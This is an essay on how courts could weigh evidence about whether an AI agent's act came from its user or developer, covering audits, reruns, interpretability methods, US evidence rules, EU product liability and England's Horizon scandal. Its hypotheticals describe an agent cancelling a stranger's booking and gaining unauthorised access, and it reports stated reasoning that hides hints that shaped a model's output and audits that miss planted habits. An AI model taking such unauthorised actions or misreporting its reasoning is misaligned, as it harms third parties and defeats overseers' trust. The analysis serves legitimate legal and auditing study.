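Giving outsiders access to the model is the most direct protection against a developer's selective reporting, but the access they need depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. Extra queries and larger auditors improved estimates of the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people much more than seeing inside the model did. A cancellation rate is also an average over outputs, so Andrew's expert would probably gain more from several hundred extra reruns than from reading activations.

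This assumes that the developer returns the model's real responses. In another of their tasks, a simulated developer sometimes substituted the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Access to the raw scores and internal layers helped. The models had only five inputs, so these results may not carry over to a system like Claude. They are still a reason for an expert to run the model herself, on the developer's premises if necessary.

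Auditors with good access can still be deceived. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

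Fixing the method before anyone sees the results limits the choice among explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted this practice, called *preregistration*, after many published findings turned out to be false positives. A preregistered plan for finding a circuit could also set a minimum standard of stability. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 80% between the circuits found across at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own circuits averaged about 56% under resampling, so by that standard many current findings would fail.

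Preregistration works less well when one side has had private access. A developer could run an analysis, get a result it likes and then register that analysis as its plan. The user cannot do this. The opposing side should therefore help set the plan, including the choice of milder message and comparison model, and the expert should make fresh runs after both sides have agreed.

Having the opposing side repeat an analysis tests whether the result depends on one expert's choices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which research groups given the same data and question reached different results. If experts with opposite incentives both find that a milder message halves the cancellation rate, their agreement is much stronger evidence than either report alone. If they disagree, comparing their settings and code should reveal why. The main obstacle is cost.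 METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model access in its investigation, far more than a person who lost a place in a gym class could spend.

A court-appointed expert could spare the weaker side some of that cost and might see confidential material that a developer wouldn't show its opponent. The expert would have no stake in the answer but would still need the developer's weights and software. Different methods may still give a neutral expert conflicting results, so she would be more useful supervising reruns of the comparisons each side proposes than giving the court a single explanation of her own.

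## What courts ask of expert and machine evidence

Before an American jury could hear even a neutral expert's results, a judge would have to find the expert's method reliable. Several methods of explaining AI models would be hard to show reliable. The European Union has instead made it easier for some victims to win without an expert's opinion. English courts start by presuming that a computer worked properly, and that presumption helped to convict hundreds of innocent people.

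### The American test for expert opinions

The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of published human data. The lower courts excluded those opinions because other scientists didn't generally accept the approach. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the sole test in federal courts, and gave judges five things to consider:

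1. Can the method be tested, and has anybody tested it?
2. Have other specialists reviewed it, for instance before publication?
3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do any standards govern how people use it?
5. Does the relevant scientific community accept it?

A method can pass without satisfying all five. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to engineers and other technical experts, so it would cover someone who investigates AI agents. An expert who found an active "transgression" feature and testified that Andrew's agent knew it was doing wrong would probably face an objection under *Joiner*.

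Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. Since December 2023, the party calling an expert has had to show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- Reliable principles and methods produced it.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

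The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had treated such requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear doubtful experts and decide how far to believe them. The 2023 amendment makes explicit that the judge must find the requirements met before the jury hears the expert. Its official note advises judges to get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

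Suppose Andrew's expert restores his agent, runs it 400 times and reports that it cancels a booking almost as often after a milder message. Counting outcomes is a reliable method, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably concentrate on the second and fourth requirements. They would ask whether the expert had the full text sent to the model, which OpenClaw doesn't save, and whether her copy of the booking system behaved like the gym's. They would also ask why she chose that milder message, and she would have a good answer if she had agreed on it with Anthropic's expert beforehand.

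State courts have their own tests for evidence. Claims in which AB 316 stops the defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy would often go to California state courts, which still require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted among specialists. Circuit diagrams and activation readings would probably fail that test today because researchers openly disagree about them. Reruns would have a better chance, since counting how often an agent does something is hardly a new technique.

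### Valid in general, valid in this case

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers advising the White House, reviewed forensic methods that match features such as fingerprints. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, separates two questions that correspond closely to the last two requirements of Rule 702.

*Foundational validity* means that a method works in general. Different examiners must reach the same answers, and studies under realistic conditions must have measured how often examiners are wrong. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner in a particular case can use the method well, did so in that case and doesn't overstate the result.

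Bite-mark analysis failed at the first step. Examiners claimed to identify a biter from marks on a victim's skin, but PCAST found that they couldn't consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. Courts had admitted such testimony for decades. Fingerprint comparison passed the first step, but PCAST warned that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. An examiner who told a jury that the method never fails would therefore be giving invalid testimony, even though the method itself is valid.

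The US Justice Department rejected much of the PCAST report and argued in 2021 that the kind of error-rate studies it demanded aren't the only way to establish that a forensic method is valid. That argument is reasonable for methods that people understand well, but less convincing for a tool that turns a model's activations into sentences, because the tool is itself a trained model and nobody can check its steps by reading them.

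No method for deciding whether an agent's action came from its user or its developer has passed PCAST's first step. AuditBench and CHIVE are the closest to the studies needed, but neither tested whether investigators can tell a user's contribution from a developer's. Staeves and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated the forensic value of explanation methods.

The blind test proposed earlier, with some habits planted through prompts and others through training, could fill this gap with a manageable number of cases. An investigator who classified 60 cases correctly could claim, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 5%. If she made two mistakes, that limit would rise to about 10%. The strength of her testimony about Andrew's agent would then depend on whether the test cases resembled it. An investigator who does well on habits planted in a small open model may do worse on a habit that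 arose by accident in Claude.

### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but a party may offer a computer's output with no expert to explain it. A technician can run a program and print its answer without knowing whether the program is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a proposed Rule 707 to address this. Under the proposed rule, if a machine's output would count as expert opinion coming from a person, the party offering it would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards.

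The proposal has made little progress since:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The judiciary published the draft for comment |
| January 2026 | The committee held two public hearings |
| 16 February 2026 | Comments closed |
| 7 May 2026 | The committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it |
| June 2026 | The parent committee met, and its report lists the rule only as under continued consideration |
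| 15 October 2026 | Date set for a small conference with AI specialists and litigators |

According to the minutes of the May meeting, 59 written comments arrived by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad because it could cover emails and faxes. Others said the draft might encourage lawyers to do without experts.

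Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department wanted no new rule for AI evidence, arguing that existing rules already apply, while civil and criminal litigators warn that judges are accepting such evidence at face value. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the May meeting that defenders were already seeing AI do analysis an expert would normally do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of software that extracts data from a phone. She said that copying the messages may need no expert, but identifying the owner's key contacts is analysis, and a judge could currently admit that conclusion through an ordinary witness.

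The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machines. It would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, unless other proof is good enough. The party offering the output would also have to notify its opponent. The committee agreed that changes this large would require another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

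The conference was meant to examine whether the rule was needed and how to word it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, proposed in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that it also consider whether the opposing side can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, which falls short of a decision to abandon Rule 707. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

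### Why interpretability experts face Rule 702 anyway

The fate of Rule 707 matters less for interpretability than it may seem, because a jury would need an expert witness to interpret activation readings and attribution scores. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says that Rule 702 covers AI when a testifying expert uses it to reach a conclusion. An expert who relied on an activation oracle would therefore have to defend both the oracle and her own reasoning.

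The committee's draft note for Rule 707 is still a useful guide to the questions such an expert would meet. It suggests that judges consider:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the opponent has access to it and enough information about how it works

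The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. A party can overcome this with an expert who describes how the system learned and with validation studies showing a low error rate. Some interpretability tools would have difficulty meeting this standard. A natural-language autoencoder, for example, is itself opaque, and in the CHIVE tests it added nothing to the transcript.

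Rule 707 would matter more for what the agent wrote. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers ask the agent to analyse its own log, and it writes that Andrew's message caused the cancellation. They offer this answer through a paralegal who typed the question. The rule against hearsay probably wouldn't exclude it, because that rule is designed for statements by people, who can be cross-examined. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply either, because no expert is testifying. A judge could still exclude the answer under more general rules, but the revised draft of Rule 707 would require Anthropic to prove that the answer is reliable.

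A line the agent wrote before cancelling is different because it is part of the event. A witness could read it aloud to show what the log contains without giving an expert opinion. But if a lawyer argues that the line reveals the true cause, someone would have to testify to the jury about how often such lines are accurate.

The same committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for fakes made with generative AI. A party who alleged such a fake would need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. A conflict between Andrew's transcript and his runtime logs might be enough to start this process. But if Andrew had deleted a sentence by hand, the draft rule would not apply. Under the current, lower standard, he would need only enough evidence for a jury to find the transcript genuine. The judge who chairs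 the parent committee asked why the stricter procedure should be limited to AI fakes. That is a good question for transcripts, because anyone can falsify one with a text editor.

The committee isn't sure this rule is needed yet. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Technology companies have been more concerned, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta.

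Interpretability evidence seems to be rarer still. The AI evidence the committee discussed in May included facial recognition, software that compares works of art, and the analysis of phone data. Its report describes no case in which a party used a model's internals, or reruns of an agent, to show whether an act came from the user or the developer. If a court has ruled on such evidence, the ruling isn't widely known. The predictions here about what judges would admit are therefore extrapolated from other kinds of expert evidence.

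### How much a finding is worth

A reliable method can still produce evidence that is almost useless to a jury. In the most common experiment in this field, investigators clarify the prompt and the harmful act disappears. That result could fit either of two rival accounts of Andrew's case. His wording may have led the agent to believe that he wanted the cancellation, or the agent may take such shortcuts for anyone who doesn't forbid them.

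Suppose also that earlier blind tests have shown how often the act vanishes under a clarified prompt. These numbers are invented:

| | Act vanishes | Act persists |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction was the source | 95% | 5% |
| The system's own choice was the source | 80% | 20% |

The likelihood ratio for a vanishing act is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A juror who thought the two accounts equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50% to 54%, and one who started at 20% should end at about 23%. This ratio is too low for even the lowest grade, "weak support", on the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 scale for putting such ratios into words. That grade starts at 2.

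A developer's expert could make the same result sound much better. She could truthfully testify that the test gives the right answer in 95% of cases where the instruction was the source. The jury would also need to hear that it gives the wrong answer in 80% of cases where the system was the source. If she said that there was a 95% chance the instruction was the source, she would be confusing the probability of getting this result if the instruction was the source with the probability that the instruction was the source, given this result.

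More validation wouldn't make the test useful. With 20 blind cases of each kind, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 1.5. With 200 of each, it would narrow to about 1.1 to 1.3, which would confirm that the finding is nearly worthless. A judge could exclude the finding under the first requirement of Rule 702 because it wouldn't help the jury.

The opposite result would be more informative, because the act would be four times as likely to persist after the clarification on the system's-choice account as on the other (0.20/0.05). The experiment is therefore worth running, but mostly for a user who expects the agent to ignore the clarification.

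When the act disappears, investigators could learn more by asking the same model, in a fresh conversation, whether an assistant should cancel the booking. Suppose the model says no in 90% of cases where the system was the source of the act and in 30% of cases where the instruction was. A "no" would then favour the system's-choice account by a factor of 3. If the two findings were independent, an expert could multiply their ratios, and the combined evidence would favour that account by a factor of about 2.5. But the findings may well not be independent, since a model that follows explicit orders closely may also be good at stating rules.

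Courts sometimes ask a narrower question, which reruns answer better. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Their reasoning was that if a factor doubles a risk, half the cases among exposed people would have happened without it. In general, if an outcome occurs at rate p₁ with a factor and p₀ without it, the probability that a particular outcome needed the factor is at least

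1 − p₀/p₁

In the earlier invented example, the agent gained unauthorised access in 40% of runs with the actual instruction, 10% with a milder one and 5% when a different model received the actual instruction. The probability that the access depended on the wording is therefore at least 1 − 10/40, or 75%, and the probability that it depended on the choice of model is at least 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%. Both are above 50%, so a court could find each to be a cause on the balance of probabilities. The formula assumes that the reruns reproduce the real situation, and not every court requires proof that a cause at least doubled the risk. A court can use the formula to assess whether a single event would have happened anyway, but not to divide the blame between two causes that both exceed 50%.

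### The five kinds of evidence compared

The table applies four of the *Daubert* considerations, leaving out peer review. It also covers whether the opposing side could repeat the test, which is especially important here because one side usually controls the model.

| Evidence | Known error rate | Can anyone test it? | Standards | Acceptance | Can the opponent repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
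| Reruns | Sampling error is easy to calculate; none for deciding the source | Yes, with blind cases | None for agents | High for counting, disputed for motives | Yes, with the files, a working copy of the website and access to the model |
| Attribution to the prompt | Over 95% success at finding planted commands in small models; 54% at finding the labelled cause in long agent records | Yes, by changing the passages | None; baselines vary | Common in research, with no agreed method | Easily for open models; slowly and expensively for closed ones |
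| Attribution to training | None for a single act | Yes, by retraining or comparing checkpoints | None | Good for checkpoints, weaker for influence scores | Rarely, because the developer has the data and checkpoints |
| Internal readings | In AuditBench, more than 42% of attempts missed the planted habit | Yes, by intervening or predicting behaviour | None | Disputed | Only with the model's weights |
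| Stated reasoning | Between 17% and 30% of hints that worked went unacknowledged, depending on the judging method; false credit to users unmeasured | Yes, by replacing the text and rerunning | None | Accepted as a lead, disputed as an explanation | Partly, because developers may withhold the full text |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they aren't a fair way to rank the methods. They do show that "known error rate" can mean several things. A court can't tell from the 54% figure, for instance, how often an expert using that method would blame the wrong party.

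The standards column is the weakest and the easiest to improve. DNA laboratories follow written protocols and take regular proficiency tests, but two experts who rerun an agent may choose different baselines, numbers of runs and definitions of the act. A short published protocol that set those choices would address much of a judge's concern about reruns without any scientific advance.

Reruns would probably survive a *Daubert* challenge if the expert limited her conclusion to how often the agent acts under stated conditions. Checkpoint comparisons should do nearly as well if the developer has kept the checkpoints. Internal readings would probably fail if offered alone. An expert might still mention one as her reason for choosing an experiment, if her opinion rested on the experiment's result. The law firm Proskauer advises litigators to prepare validation and explainability materials whether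 or not Rule 707 is adopted.

### Europe shifts the burden of proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A victim must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. This could be nearly impossible for a complex AI system, so the directive helps victims in two ways.

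The first is disclosure. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an accessible way. Stored prompts and test results would be obvious requests. It is less clear whether a court could order a developer to run new experiments on its model.

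The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
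- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The stranger in the gym case couldn't use any of this, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a lost place in a class. Suppose an agent had deleted a stranger's family photographs while freeing up space for its user. The stranger would need to show that a defect was plausible, and could then ask for the developer's records. If the developer didn't comply, the court would presume the defect, and the stranger wouldn't have to show what happened inside the model.

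The source of the action would matter afterwards. The user's contribution doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the stranger, but the developer may try to recover some of the money from the user under national law. The developer could also offer reruns of the agent to rebut a presumption, for example by showing that it deletes files only when a user explicitly tells it to. If the user is the one who suffered the damage, a court can reduce the compensation because of the user's own fault, and the two sides would argue directly about the user's instruction.

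The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims, including some against users. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. That presumption would have replaced some of the evidence about whether an action came from the user or the developer. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims against a user such as Andrew, with no common presumption about why an AI system acted.

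### England's presumption about computers

English civil courts control experts differently from American ones. An expert needs the court's permission to give evidence and owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the party paying. These rules should reduce selective reporting by interested parties, but they don't give an expert access to a developer's model.

English courts are much more trusting of the machines themselves, and presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had operated properly. The Law Commission considered this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, after which the ordinary presumption applied.

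In the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that the people running the branches couldn't explain. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 of these people, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The defendants said the money had never been missing. To rebut the presumption, they needed evidence of faults in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records and often failed to disclose them.

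A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

These prosecutions were also disputes about whether a result came from the user or from the system. The user had no access to the system's internals, and the organisation that did had reasons to blame the user. Many cases might have been resolved early if the defence had been able to do reruns or study the source code. The error logs that finally mattered were ordinary business records, which supports Staeves and colleagues' advice to look at a company's documents before examining its model.

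It isn't obvious what the presumption would mean for an AI agent. A court could sensibly presume that the recorder saved Andrew's messages correctly, but it would be a serious mistake to presume that the agent "worked properly" in the sense of doing what he asked, since that is the point in dispute. An agent can cancel a stranger's booking without any bug in its software. Its developer could truthfully say that the model computed its output exactly as designed, but that wouldn't help the court decide whether the instruction called for the cancellation.

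Reform has been slow. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on changing how criminal courts treat evidence produced by software, but the consultation did not cover civil claims over an agent. A later report on civil cases, described in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026), makes recommendations on witness statements and expert evidence, but it concerns how people use AI to prepare those documents. A stranger who sued Andrew in England would still have to produce some evidence that Andrew's agent had gone wrong before its developer had to explain anything.
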